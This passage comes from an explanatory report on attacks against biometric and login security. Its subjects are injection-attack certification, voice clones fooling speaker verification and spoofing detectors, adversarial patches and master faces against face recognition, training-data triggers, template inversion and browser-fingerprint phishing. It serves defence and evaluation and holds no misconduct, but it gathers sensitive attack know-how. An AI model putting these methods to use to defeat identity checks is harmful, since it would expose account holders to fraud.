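| Substantial | At least 10 | At least 2 | 25 working days |
| High | At least 15 | At least 3 | At least 30 working days |

Testers first try to inject anything at all. If they cannot do so in the time allowed, they do not need to make the fakes. iProov (2026) points out that this step separates products that block injection from products that let a video in and then detect it. Testers also measure how often the product rejects genuine users (its BPCER), and the draft gives a rate above 15% as an example of one too high for a positive result.

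The draft does not use an APCER for injection. One successful attack shows that a weakness exists, and repeating it shows that an attacker can exploit the weakness. Testers then give the attack points for the time, skill, inside knowledge, equipment and access needed to discover it and to repeat it. Suppose an expert needs five days to find an attack and half a day to repeat it. The attack earns 3 + 3 points for time and 5 + 4 for expertise. If nothing else earns points, the total is 15, in the "basic" band of 10 to 19. An attack with 40 points or more rates as "high".

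Only attacks rated at or below the level being tested count towards the result. A product can therefore pass at the Substantial level even if the testers broke in repeatedly, as long as their attack was difficult enough to be rated high.

In May 2026, the vendor Aware reported that testers had made 600 injection attempts, using ten kinds of fake and four methods, and that none had succeeded (ID Tech Wire, 2026). If the attempts were independent, the 95% upper bound on the overall success rate would be 0.5%. But an attacker who finds one weak combination of fake and method can keep using it, so the success rate for each combination also matters. There are 40 combinations, or 15 attempts each if the testers spread them evenly, and 15 failed attempts are compatible with a success rate of up to 18%.

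A pass also covers only the fakes that the laboratory had at the time. Biometric Update reported that when Keyless became the first vendor to pass at the High level, CLR Labs said the product had withstood every attack "we tested for". Carta's own slides state that no system is invulnerable. SIS's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026), the Swedish edition of the specification, also excludes the evaluation of cryptographic mechanisms such as secure chips. A buyer who relies on attestation therefore needs to have it assessed separately.

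Biometric Update's *BixeLab testing activity highlights expansion of biometric assurance* reports that the main US programme for accrediting laboratories did not yet cover CEN/TS 18099 when the test laboratory BixeLab evaluated one product, so BixeLab could describe its work only as "in close alignment" with the specification. Europe is moving towards compulsory testing. Biometric Update's *Unissey levels-up biometric injection attack detection certification* reports that a European standard for identity proofing, ETSI 119 461, is on track to require High-level certification from qualified trust service providers, the companies that EU law authorises to provide services such as legally binding electronic signatures.

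## Can a voice still prove who is speaking?

A matching voice alone is no longer good evidence that the account's owner is speaking. In an experiment published in January 2026, open-source cloning tools got past a strict voice matcher in 43% to 83% of attempts. Software that detects cloned speech works well on fakes like those it trained on and much worse on others. A bank also has less to examine on a phone call than in an app, because it receives only compressed sound and cannot inspect the caller's device.

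### Two models, two questions

Speaker verification works like face matching, with embeddings of voices instead of faces. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of system. Some need a fixed phrase, such as "My voice is my password", which customers say up to five times when they enrol in HSBC's *Voice ID*. Other systems accept any speech, so they can run in the background while the caller talks to an agent.

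The matcher measures how much a voice resembles the customer's. A second model, the spoofing detector, estimates whether the speech is genuine or machine-made, whoever the speaker is. Amazon's Connect Voice ID, a product for call centres, kept the two results separate. A call centre set the minimum match score between 0 and 100 (AWS, *AuthenticationConfiguration*) and received a spoofing risk from 0 to 100 (AWS, *VoiceSpoofingRisk*).

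The matcher cannot also detect clones, because cloning tools reproduce the same features that it compares. Wenger, Bronckers and colleagues (2021), in *Hello, It's Me*, tested SV2TTS, a cloning tool that needs only five seconds of the victim's speech. It turns that speech into an embedding, then generates new speech to fit the embedding. The open-source matcher Resemblyzer relies on the same research into speaker embeddings. A matcher also has to recognise a customer who has a cold or a bad phone line, so it is trained to ignore small oddities in the sound, which may include the flaws of a clone.

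Wenger and colleagues could use SV2TTS and a second tool to imitate about 60% of speakers well enough to fool Microsoft Azure, WeChat and Amazon Alexa within a handful of attempts. An attacker could realistically make that many attempts, since WeChat allowed six voice logins a day before requiring a password.

### Newer clones against a strict matcher

Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, tested more recent tools on 50 Mandarin speakers, half of them women. They trained three open-source systems on 20 minutes of each person's speech. They set the matcher's threshold for a false match rate of 0.01%, meaning it would wrongly accept one stranger in 10,000.

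| Cloning tool | Method | Clones accepted | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bert-VITS2 | Turns text into speech | 82.7% | 0.679 |
| GPT-SoVITS | Turns text into speech | 56.2% | 0.598 |
| RVC | Turns one person's speech into another's voice | 43.1% | 0.558 |

Even clones from the least successful tool passed verification more than 4,000 times as often as a random stranger would. The average Bert-VITS2 clone scores between 0.6 and 0.8, the typical range for two genuine recordings of one person, so a threshold strict enough to reject such clones would also reject many customers.

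These rates do not apply directly to any bank. The abstract mentions commercial speaker verification, but the paper describes a matcher that the researchers trained themselves on a public collection of voices. They do not report how often it rejected genuine speakers. Twenty minutes of clear speech is easy to find for a podcaster or a politician but much harder to find for most bank customers. GPT-SoVITS can clone a voice from half a minute to two minutes of speech, but the experiment did not measure how well clones made from such short samples pass.

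### Detectors and unfamiliar fakes

Hong and colleagues also trained a spoofing detector. On new speakers cloned by the same three tools, its equal error rate (EER) was 0.83%. On speech from eight other generators, the EER was 24.84%, so it misjudged about a quarter of the fakes and a quarter of the genuine clips.

The second test had only 326 clips, 157 real and 169 fake. If the clips were independent, a sample this small would put the true error rate on fakes between about 18% and 31%, still far above 0.83%. The choice of clips is a bigger problem. Most came from systems that are closed or exist only as demonstrations, and developers tend to publish their best-sounding examples. With about 21 fakes per generator, a few unusually good ones could strongly affect the results.

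Detectors sometimes catch fakes from unfamiliar generators. The same model had EERs of 3.48% and 4.59% on two English collections from 2021, although it had trained on Mandarin and on no fakes from the tools used in those collections. Hong and colleagues attribute many of the failures on the newer clips to diffusion models, which produce speech with natural rhythm and breathing and without the sound errors the detector had learned to find.

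*ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026) provides firmer evidence from a much larger test, an international contest with 53 teams. The speech came from almost 2,000 people reading aloud in their own rooms with their own microphones. The organisers supplied eight kinds of fake for training and eight more for development, then tested the entries on 16 new kinds. One track tested spoofing detectors alone, on about 680,000 clips. The other tested complete systems, which had to reject both fakes and real speech from anyone other than the claimed speaker.

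Each track had a closed version, in which teams could train only on specified data, and an open version, in which they could start from large speech models trained on other recordings. The organisers ranked the detectors by a cost:

cost = 1.90 × (share of genuine clips refused) + (share of fakes accepted)

A detector that accepts everything gets an error score of 1, and a perfect one gets 0. Wrongful refusals count nearly twice as much as wrongful acceptances. The organisers ranked each entry by the lowest error score it could reach with the best threshold, which they found afterwards from the correct answers.

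Seven of the 16 attacks were adversarial examples, which are clones altered by a further calculated change to mislead the detector, the matcher or both. In the closed version, Malafide, which targets detectors, substantially raised their error scores. Malacopula, which targets matchers, affected detectors less but raised the typical error score of complete systems by more than 0.1 on a similar scale. The large speech models reduced these effects, though adversarial attacks generally remained harder to detect than ordinary clones.

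In the closed version, the hardest fakes to detect came from MaryTTS, which joins short pieces of recorded human speech. This method, called unit selection, predates neural networks in speech synthesis. Because the pieces are real speech, they probably lack the traces a detector learns from neural fakes. Two modern cloning tools were the easiest to detect. In the open version, MaryTTS was among the easiest to detect, and a clone from YourTTS, a neural tool, was the hardest. How dangerous a fake is therefore depends on how the detector was trained as well as on how advanced the tool is.

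Compression makes detection harder because it discards detail and adds distortion. The hardest case was Encodec, a neural network that compresses and rebuilds sound, leaving traces in genuine speech that resemble those of a clone. Among the better half of entries in the open version, the median cost was 0.26 with Encodec and below 0.2 with every other kind of compression. The next hardest were the narrow-band formats, which keep only the range of frequencies used in ordinary phone calls. Hong and colleagues found almost no effect from compression, but they tested MP3 and OGG files, which preserve far more of the sound. Background noise raised their detector's EER from 0.83% to 16.24%, and training on noisy speech reduced it to 2.55%.

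The contest's best detectors also lost accuracy outside the contest. Four of the top five teams in the open version agreed to run their systems on other collections. Their EERs were between 3.3% and 4.3% on a sample from ASVspoof 5 but above 10% in 19 of 20 tests on other data, reaching 26.63% in one. The highest rates came from fakes made for the 2019 and 2021 contests, so newer cloning tools cannot fully explain the drop in accuracy. Detectors also learn the peculiarities of a collection, such as its recording conditions, so a detector trained on other recordings could lose accuracy on a bank's calls.

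Adding training data helped only somewhat. Wang and colleagues trained another detector on seven combinations of past contest data and ran each version on 14 test sets. The best version still had an average equal error rate (EER) of 11.03%.

### How the best detector let everything through

The winning detector in the open version accepted every clip, real or fake, at the threshold the organisers had fixed in advance. It ranked clips well, but its scores were on a different scale from the threshold.

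The organisers had designed the threshold for log-likelihood ratios, a measure of evidence that forensic voice experts also use:

score = ln (probability of this sound if genuine ÷ probability of this sound if fake)

A score of 0 means that the sound is equally probable either way. Positive scores favour genuine speech and negative scores favour a fake. The threshold need not be 0, because the two errors have different weights. The 1.90 in the cost formula combines the harm of each error with the expected share of fakes. It is therefore worth accepting a clip unless its sound is more than 1.90 times as probable for a fake as for genuine speech. That puts the limit at a ratio of 1/1.90, or about 0.53:

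threshold = ln (1/1.90) = −ln 1.90 ≈ −0.64

The winning entry, T45, gave scores between 0 and 1, which were probably its estimates of how likely each clip was to be genuine. Even a score of 0 is above the threshold of −0.64, so T45 rejected no genuine clips and accepted every fake. Its cost was therefore 1.90 × 0 + 1 = 1, the same as having no detector.

The repair takes one line of arithmetic. If p is the original score, the new score is ln (p ÷ (1 − p)). These made-up scores show the effect:

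| Original score | Decision at −0.64 | Rescaled score | Decision at −0.64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Accept | −2.94 | Refuse |
| 0.30 | Accept | −0.85 | Refuse |
| 0.40 | Accept | −0.41 | Accept |
| 0.90 | Accept | 2.20 | Accept |

On the original scale, the correct threshold would have been about 0.34. The rescaling leaves the clips in the same order, so it does not change the EER or the entry's place in the ranking. Wang and colleagues found that it greatly improved T45's decisions. The rescaling is only approximate because it assumes that the original probabilities were accurate and that genuine and fake speech had equal weight in training. Another entry, T27, had learned its conversion from labelled examples and made good decisions without correction.

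The contest did not require log-likelihood ratios, so T45's team broke no rule. But a call centre cannot use the correct answers to pick the best threshold afterwards. An agent who saw a score of 0.30 next to a threshold of −0.64 would think the caller had passed comfortably, when the score meant a 70% chance of a fake. Even when a model ranks callers almost perfectly, users can misjudge a caller if they cannot read the score as a probability.

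A detector's flags are also less reliable when impostors are rare. *The voice fraud threat to banking* (Goldstein and Sattar, 2026) cites data in which about one in 750 banking calls was flagged as potentially fraudulent. Suppose that one call in 750 really is a clone and that a detector misclassifies 3.3% of clones and 3.3% of genuine callers. In 75,000 calls, it would catch about 97 of the 100 clones but also flag about 2,470 genuine customers. Only about one in 27 flagged callers would be an impostor, so an agent who treated every flag as proof of fraud would usually be wrong.

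### What banks and call centres do now

Two large suppliers have left the market. Microsoft's notice *What is speaker recognition?* gives 30 September 2025 as the retirement date for Azure's speaker recognition, and Amazon set 20 May 2026 as the end of support for Connect Voice ID. These exits do not prove that the technology failed, since Amazon recommended that its customers move to Pindrop, which also sells voice authentication, and combine it with other checks. In Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop*, the consultant Simon Marchand attributes Amazon's exit to a lack of investment and expertise. ValidSoft, which sells a competing product, argues that voice authentication is a job for specialists.

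Some institutions were still adopting voice authentication in 2025. Biometric Update reports that Metro Credit Union in Massachusetts, which has nearly 200,000 members, chose a system that lets members get into their accounts with just their voice. The Associated Press' *OpenAI's Sam Altman warns of AI voice fraud crisis in banking* (2025) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025 that accepting a voiceprint as authentication was "a crazy thing to still be doing" and that AI had "fully defeated" it.

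Reporters have fooled banks with cloned voices. IAPP's *Reporter hacks into own bank account using AI-generated voice recording* (2023) describes how a Vice reporter got into his own Lloyds Bank account with a free AI clone of his voice. *Deepfakes in the Financial Sector*, from the financial industry's security organisation FS-ISAC, says a Wall Street Journal reporter did something similar two months later. These cases show that the attack can work but not how often it does, and both reporters knew their own account details. FS-ISAC sees the danger at banks that allow voice authentication "without additional measures", where a criminal with voice samples and stolen personal data can move money.

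HSBC's web page offers Voice ID in place of the telephone security number and tells customers that fraudsters "can't replicate your voice". The experiments contradict that statement. The bank's record against older kinds of fraud is a better argument for Voice ID. HSBC UK (2021) reported that the rate of attempted telephone fraud had fallen by half in a year and that Voice ID, then with 2.8 million active users, had protected almost £249 million. A voice check stops a thief who has only a stolen security number. However, the figures predate today's cloning tools, and a count of stopped fraud excludes any clone the bank failed to notice.

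The same belief appears in a Financial Ombudsman Service ruling made almost three years after the Lloyds break-in. A customer of first direct, an HSBC brand, failed its voice check and complained that the system struggled with regional accents. In *DRN-5929733*, which gave the customer until February 2026 to respond, the ombudsman rejected the complaint and found the bank's use of Voice ID reasonable, partly because a voice "cannot be guessed or imitated like a password or PIN".

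The ombudsman also noted that reception on the call was poor and that staff had offered the customer another way to verify his identity. HSBC likewise transfers callers on bad lines to an agent, who asks security questions. Genuine customers need this alternative, but impostors can use it too, so the voice check adds little protection against someone who already knows the answers. The agent is also unlikely to recognize a synthetic voice. In a survey of 200 people by Wenger and colleagues, listeners could distinguish synthetic speech from the real speaker about half the time when they did not know the voice, and nearly 80% of the time when they did.

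Goldstein and Sattar, who work for a fraud-intelligence company, defend voice analysis as one signal among several, writing that banks typically combine it with the caller's behaviour and transaction details. They also write that many detectors lose accuracy on real phone audio and are hard for front-line staff to interpret. McConvey (2026) reports in *Deepfakes, social engineering push identity checks into live conversations* that vendors including Pindrop are also adding checks that continue throughout a call. These checks give a detector more speech to examine than a single passphrase does.

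Goldstein and Sattar also mention watermarks, hidden markers that makers of legitimate voice generators could add to their output. A watermark would expose a criminal who used such a generator, but its absence would reveal little, because genuine callers' voices have none and criminals can choose tools that do not add one.

Extra security checks add less protection when one theft can defeat several of them. A criminal who has cloned a customer's voice may also have bought their date of birth and account number, so asking for those adds little. Requiring confirmation on the customer's own phone adds more, because neither the clone nor the stolen data gives the criminal access to the device.

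## Why can small, calculated changes to an input fool a recognition model?

A recognition model combines thousands of pixel values into a score. An attacker who can work out how each value affects the score can shift all of them slightly in the direction that helps the attack, and the effects add up even when nobody can see the changes. The altered images, called adversarial examples, work well on current face models when the attacker submits a digital image. Recent tests in front of real cameras are small, and they mostly measure how often people avoid recognition rather than how often they pass as someone else.

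### How tiny changes add up

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, describe the attack as an optimisation: find the change that alters the model's output most while staying within a size limit. For an attacker who wants to pass as a particular user, this becomes:

maximise cos(F(x + δ), t), with every entry of δ between −ε and +ε

Here x is the attacker's own picture, δ is the list of changes to its pixels, F is the matcher and t is the victim's template. The limit ε keeps the change too small to notice. In the earlier example, the template was (1, 2, 2) and a stranger's embedding of (2, −1, 2) scored 0.44. If the change moves that embedding to (2, 1, 2), the score rises to 0.89 and the system accepts the stranger.

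A linear score, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, shows why small changes are enough. Suppose it has 10,000 inputs between 0 and 1, and the weights have an average size of 0.01, ignoring plus and minus signs. The attacker raises each input that has a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers each input that has a negative weight by 0.01. The score then moves by:

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1.0

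A shift of 0.01 is about two and a half of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image. Random noise of the same size moves the score far less than a calculated change does, because the noise's effects mostly cancel. If every weight is exactly 0.01 in size, noise typically moves the score by about 0.01, a hundredth as much as the calculated change.

Many neural networks respond almost linearly to small input changes, although they are not linear overall. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) cites early research that attributed the weakness to "excessive linearity". An attacker with the model can calculate its gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the output. The fastest method takes one step in the direction given by the gradient, while stronger methods take many small steps and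 recalculate the gradient after each. In an example from Guo and colleagues, a model identified a robin with 98.23% confidence, but gave a wrong answer when each pixel's brightness changed by at most four levels.

The attacker can also confine the change to one region, such as a pair of spectacles, and make it larger there. If the spectacles cover 600 of the 10,000 inputs, each must shift by about 0.17 to move the score by 1.0. A shift that large is plainly visible, but it can pass as a pattern on the frames. The same mathematics applies to other inputs, including the altered voice clones in ASVspoof 5 and malware files, though a change to malware must leave the program working.

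### What the attacker wants and knows

An impersonation attack makes the system accept the attacker as a particular user, while an evasion attack makes it fail to recognise a person. Evasion is usually easier because any wrong answer will do. It is of little use at a login, where it makes the system refuse a genuine user, but it can help someone get past a check for duplicates when applying for a second driving licence under another name.

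With full access to a model, an attacker can calculate gradients directly. Companies rarely publish their models, so most outsiders have query-only access, which lets them submit inputs and see the outputs. They can search by trial and error, or use a method called transfer, in which they build the altered input on a substitute model and hope that it also fools the real one. Transfer can work because face models trained separately often arrange faces in similar ways. *Breaking High Confidence* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2026) describes this pattern as almost preserving the distances between embeddings.

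In *Adv-TGD*, Ahmadieh and Karimian (2026) used an image generator to subtly reshape the attacker's face, then measured how often the altered images fooled a model they had not been optimised on. They paired 1,000 faces from each of two photo collections with target identities, optimised each image on three face models and tested it on a fourth. The altered images matched the target in 85.9% of cases on average, ranging from 63.4% when tested on FaceNet to 96.2% on MobileFace. An older method that adds pixel noise averaged 41.4%.

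These rates are for a lenient threshold, with a false match rate (FMR) of 1%. Even the unaltered faces matched their targets 4.3% of the time. The researchers also tested the commercial service Face++, and *Flux-Guard* (2026) reports tests of a similar attack on Face++ and Aliyun. Both studies give the services' similarity scores, which show that the attacks had an effect but not how often a login would succeed.

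An evasion example can fail to transfer to another system because that system crops the face differently. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) built and tested their examples on the same face model, changing only the software that finds and crops the face. In the worst combination, the success rate fell from 100% to 22%. A slightly different crop shifts and rescales the calculated pattern, so its pixels no longer line up with the weights it was designed for. Optimising each example over several crops at once improved transfer by up to 27%.

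### From printed spectacles to phone screens

A physical object made to fool a recognition model must still work when the light, camera angle and printed colours vary. Attackers therefore optimise its average effect over many simulated conditions, which makes them less likely to end up with a pattern that works well in only one.

The best-known early demonstration is *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), in which Mahmood Sharif and colleagues printed patterns on spectacle frames to fool face recognition models. They had full access to the models, each of which could recognise only 10 or 143 people. Across six impersonation attempts, the models mistook the wearer for the target in 16% to 100% of the pictures. One male researcher passed as the actress Milla Jovovich in about 88% of his. Attacking a modern login differs because the attacker must match one user's template without seeing the model.

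Kaznacheev and colleagues designed a printed forehead patch using about 10,000 queries to the ArcFace model, then tested it on ten people who walked towards a camera indoors and outdoors. ArcFace misidentified the wearer in 63% to 72% of video frames, and FaceNet, which the researchers had not used in the design, did so in 92% to 99%.

The calculated pattern explains only part of the FaceNet result. In a digital version of the test, the patch fooled FaceNet in 86.4% of cases, but a picture of another person's forehead fooled it in 68.2%. The calculation made a much clearer difference on ArcFace, where the patch succeeded in 80.7% of cases and the other forehead in 5.7%.

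A commercial camera was harder to fool. In *From Pixels to Reality*, Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026) displayed patches on a phone that five volunteers held near their mouths. The researchers built the patches using three open face models and knew nothing about the camera's software. Their best version stopped the camera from identifying the volunteer in 56% of attempts, compared with 24% to 28% for older methods. A blank screen or random pattern did not have this effect.

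Neither physical test measured impersonation or included a liveness check. Such a check may detect a flat patch even though the person wearing it is alive. The survey *Face De-Identification* (2026) reports that flat accessories work less well against liveness checks and on commercial systems. Researchers have responded with 3D-printed shapes that fit the face. According to *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026), physical attacks often need manufacturing, equipment or a design made for one person.

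### Faces and fingerprints that match many people

A master face or master print is designed to match as many people as possible, so the attacker does not need to know what the victim looks like. *DeepMasterPrints* (2018), by Philip Bontrager and colleagues, demonstrated this with generated fingerprints. At a false match rate (FMR) of 0.1%, one generated print could match more than a fifth of the people in a test collection. Small phone sensors make the attack easier because they record only part of a finger. The phone stores several partial prints, and a fake needs to match only one of them.

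Early master faces also received wide attention, but later studies found that they worked only on outdated systems. Against modern face models, they did no better than ordinary strangers' faces. *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* recounts these findings and revives the attack by tailoring the faces to a particular commercial service. The researchers paid about $100 for access to the same service that a target company might use, and used its responses to map how it arranges faces. They then chose a small set of points close to as many people's embeddings as possible and generated a face for each point.

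Master faces match more people than ordinary faces do, but still only a small share. In the best case, on an open model with a false match rate of 0.001%, five attempts with master faces succeeded against 0.076% of people, or about one in 1,300. That was 9.5 times the share for ordinary faces, 0.008%. On Amazon Rekognition, with a false match rate of 0.01%, 30 attempts with master faces succeeded against 0.82% of people, compared with 0.29% for ordinary faces. The researchers did not test the faces on a company's live login.

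The danger grows when a system compares each visitor with everyone on its list, as a door camera might. If a set of master faces matches a share ρ of people, the chance that it matches at least one of N enrolled people is:

1 − (1 − ρ)ᴺ

Based on the Amazon figures, when 100 people are enrolled, the attacker has a 56% chance of success with master faces and a 26% chance with ordinary ones. Both are far too high, so such a system needs a stricter threshold than a login to a single account.

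### Triggers planted during training

An ordinary adversarial example exploits a weakness that the model already has, while a training-data attack creates a new one. The attacker adds pictures to the training data that contain a chosen pattern, such as a particular pair of glasses, and labels them so that the model learns to link the pattern to the wrong answer. The pattern then triggers that answer. The model behaves normally when the pattern is absent, so an ordinary accuracy test doesn't reveal the attack.

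Kilany and Mahfouz note that such attacks often occur when the attacker has access to the training database. That makes them harder to start than an attack at login, but a successful one can affect every service that uses the model. In a liveness check, as in the poisoning attack described earlier, the trigger only has to make the model classify the input as live, whereas in a matcher it must move the wearer's embedding close to the template of the person the attacker wants to impersonate.

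### Rebuilding a face from a stolen template

An attacker can turn a stolen template, which is a list of numbers, back into a usable face. The attacker first runs many public photos through the face model to collect pairs of pictures and embeddings, then trains a second neural network to reconstruct the pictures from their embeddings. Given the stolen template, this network produces a face that the matcher places close to the victim's.

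Kim and colleagues collected results for such attacks on a standard set of photos. Three methods that queried the face model without access to its internals succeeded in 94% to 98% of cases at a false match rate (FMR) of 0.1%. Another method succeeded in 73% of cases at an FMR of 0.01%. The methods differ, so the stricter threshold may not explain the whole difference in success rates.

These were digital tests without liveness checks. To log in, the attacker would still have to show the rebuilt face to a camera or inject it. They would also need to steal the embedding, so the results strengthen the case for keeping templates on the user's phone and storing them in transformed form, both described earlier.

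### Altered brainwave recordings

Some researchers propose brainwaves as a biometric that nobody can photograph. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Neural Biomarker Identification Systems*, Tapal and Bagley (September 2026) tested whether an attacker could log in by altering someone else's stolen recording. They used six public datasets of electroencephalography (EEG), which measures the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp. Their main attack required no knowledge of the system's design and relied only on whether the system accepted each attempt. It used those results to find which of eight kinds of alteration, such as adding noise or mixing in another recording, worked best.

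The researchers set the threshold to refuse about 10% of genuine recordings. They also measured how often the system accepted other people's recordings with no alteration:

| What the person was doing | Unaltered recordings accepted | Altered recordings accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Watching rapid images or letters | 10.3% and 11.1% | 13.5% and 16.2% |
| Resting | 81.2% to 89.6% | 76.0% to 85.7% |
| Imagining hand movements | 0% and 7.4% | 0% and 5.4% |

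The high figures for resting are weak evidence that the attack works. The system was already failing before the attack, because one person's resting recordings vary so much that they overlap with other people's. Most alterations reduced the attacker's success. The system also accepted recordings made during a different task against a resting template about 46% of the time.

The attack helped a little when people were watching images or letters, but each run took 1,000 attempts, far more than a login would normally allow. Authentication based on imagined movement mostly resisted the attack. A stronger attack, which used a substitute model, reached 11.4% on one of those two datasets, mainly because of six of its 20 people. Without the first column of results, a reader could easily have thought the attack was powerful when the biometric was useless.

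### Training against the attack and cleaning the input

Adversarial training adds altered pictures with the correct identity to the training data. In effect, it looks for the model with the smallest error under the worst change that the size limit allows:

minimise over models: average of (largest error over allowed δ)

Developers who train a model against attacks must keep generating new ones as the model changes, so training takes longer. Kilany and Mahfouz add that a model trained against one kind of attack may still fail against another.

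Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *StyleAT*, with Sharif as a co-author, dealt with changes to age, pose or expression, which are too large for defences against pixel noise. They created a faster attack so that they could afford to use it during training. Their training objective combines three errors, with weights that add up to 1:

total = a × (error on clean pictures) + b × (error on altered faces) + c × (error on altered faces with added pixel noise)

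Any weight given to the attacks in training leaves less for ordinary pictures, and if accuracy on those fell, a login system would refuse more users, make more false matches or both. The method raised accuracy under the researchers' own evasion attack by up to 28.6%, while defences designed for other attacks raised it by at most 6.0%. It also raised accuracy by up to 46.3% under DiffPrivate, an attack that was not used in training. Shapira and colleagues did not test physical objects.

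The alternative is to clean the input instead of changing the model. Simple filters blur or compress the picture. Diffusion purification, a newer method, adds random noise to mask the attacker's pattern, then uses an image generator to remove the noise. The generator may also alter details that identify the user. *Keep It Real* (2025) shows large differences between cleaned versions of the same picture, and a model can misclassify a picture that it would otherwise have classified correctly. Shapira and colleagues found that purification helped against DiffPrivate, which hides pixel noise among its visible changes, but made their own attack more successful.

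A filter can look excellent in a test where the attacker does not know about it. If P is the filter, an attacker who does know can include it in the calculation:

maximise cos(F(P(x + δ)), t)

*Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, reports that attackers have broken diffusion purification by calculating gradients through the whole cleaning process, which lets them design a change to survive it. Such tests take a lot of computation. One successful attack in *Keep It Real* occupied two data-centre processors for two days, so a defence may seem strong only because its testers stopped early.

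Some hardened models withstand new attacks. Shapira and colleagues' tests included attackers who knew both the model and its defence. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) tested a newer attack on several hardened face models and found one vulnerable, while the other adversarially trained models resisted it.

### How often do criminals use these attacks?

There is no reliable count of adversarial examples in real fraud. Persona categorizes rejected selfies by route and by AI-generated content, so adversarial examples would not appear as a separate category in its figures. A successful adversarial example might not appear at all, because the service would record a normal login.

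Attacks that use calculated changes are probably rarer than simple fakes because they take more work. A criminal who can inject video can use a recording of the victim, which criminal marketplaces sell cheaply, and a calculated change is useful mainly if that recording fails. A new physical attack may not need calculation either. *Ghost Attack* used a tablet and a sheet of glass to reflect the victim's face over the attacker's, and fooled face models without access to them, although the "attackers" in the test were faces on a laptop screen.

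The balance could shift as tools become easier to use. Leonenkova and colleagues built a website that turns an uploaded portrait into personal patches in ten minutes to an hour, so the user doesn't need to understand the mathematics.

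## Can behaviour and device signals catch an impostor at login?

Device and location signals catch most impostors who have only a stolen password, but fewer of those who have also copied details of the victim's browser. In a test on LinkedIn logins, these signals caught nearly 100% of the first group and 74% of the second, while also flagging 10% of genuine logins. Typing rhythm is weaker evidence on its own. AI agents complicate both kinds of check because an agent logging in with the owner's permission can look like an attacker.

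### How a service scores a login

Risk-based authentication compares each login with the user's history to produce a risk score. The system in *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (2026) records the device, location, time, browser version, network address and login success rate. *AdaptAuth* (2025) adds mouse movement and touch data. According to *Improving Password Security*, a website by researchers in the field, the service lets the user in if the score is low, refuses if it is high, and asks for more proof, such as confirmation of an email address, if it is in between.

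Freeman, Jain and colleagues (2016) published the first public evaluation of such a system in *Who Are You?*, using LinkedIn data. Their score is a likelihood ratio, like the one for cloned voices but without the logarithm. Attacks are on top, so a higher score is more suspicious. With two signals, treated as independent, it becomes:

score = [P(network | attack) ÷ P(network | user)] × [P(browser | attack) ÷ P(browser | user)]

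The full formula has another factor for how attractive the account is to attackers and how often its owner logs in. The example below sets that factor to 1. It uses made-up figures for a user who makes 90% of their logins from home and 80% with one browser. The service asks for more proof if the score is above 10 and refuses the login if it is above 500.

| Login | Network | Browser | Score | Decision |
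|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home network, usual browser | 1% ÷ 90% ≈ 0.011 | 20% ÷ 80% = 0.25 | 0.003 | Accept |
| New network, usual browser | 5% ÷ 0.1% = 50 | 20% ÷ 80% = 0.25 | 12.5 | Ask for more proof |
| New network, new browser | 5% ÷ 0.1% = 50 | 20% ÷ 1% = 20 | 1,000 | Refuse |

The second login might come from a user in a hotel. If one login in 1,000 is an attack, a score of 12.5 means only about a 1% chance of an attack, so refusing the login would usually block the account's owner. A score of 1,000 means a chance of about 50%.

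A service rarely has enough confirmed attacks to count how often attackers use each network. Freeman and colleagues therefore work it out from the network's reputation:

P(network | attack) = P(attack | network) × P(network) ÷ P(attack)

Suppose that 1% of all logins come from a certain network, that 0.5% of those logins are attacks, and that 0.1% of all logins are attacks. The share of attacks that come from that network is then 0.005 × 0.01 ÷ 0.001 = 5%, the figure in the table. The method reserves a small probability for networks the user has never used, because a probability of zero would make the score infinite. A new address from the user's usual internet provider gets a higher probability than one from a new country.

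The LinkedIn test used six months of login history and two signals, the network address and the browser's description of itself. At the setting that flagged 10% of genuine logins, the address alone caught 44% of account takeover attempts and the browser description alone caught 47%. Combining the two signals, with weights learned from known attacks, caught 89%.

The 74% figure comes from a simulated phishing attacker who copied the victim's browser description and used an IP address in the victim's country. Without the reputation scores, detection of this attacker fell to 19%. Most of the protection against a careful impostor therefore came from knowing which addresses had a record of abuse, and much less came from the user's own history.

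Wiefling, Dürmuth and Lo Iacono (2021), in *What's in Score for Website Users*, later found that a service needs only a few signals for good security and usability. Signals that the server measures itself, such as the time a message takes to travel to the user's device and back, are hard to fake. Wiefling, Jørgensen and colleagues (2022), in *Pump Up Password Security!*, found that with well-chosen settings users benefit after a few logins. Other researchers replace the formula with learned models. Sasikumar and Nagarajan, in *A hybrid machine learning and explainable AI framework for optimizing risk-based authentication*, combine three such models to predict the probability that someone has taken over the account.

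### Copied browsers and stolen sessions

A browser fingerprint is a detailed description of the user's device, which can include the installed fonts, the screen size and the exact way the device draws a test image. Any website can collect these details, so a phishing page can record them along with the victim's password.

In *Phish in Sheep's Clothing*, Lin, Ilia and colleagues (2022) avoided the second login step at 10 of 16 services by imitating the victim's browser fingerprint on another device. The 10 included a bank, a credit card company and a cryptocurrency trading service. The attack failed against services that also required a network address the victim had used before.

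The researchers reported the problem to the affected companies, so some of the ten may have fixed it. Sanchez-Rola, Bilge and colleagues (2023) found in *Rods with Laser Beams* that the share of phishing pages using fingerprinting techniques doubled between the first and last months of their study. A cryptographic key stored on the device avoids this weakness because a phishing page cannot read it.

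Freeman and colleagues call a signal phishable if an attacker can copy it after observing a single login. A signal that is hard to copy is not necessarily useful. The time between logins, for example, is not phishable, but in the LinkedIn data it looked much the same for owners and attackers.

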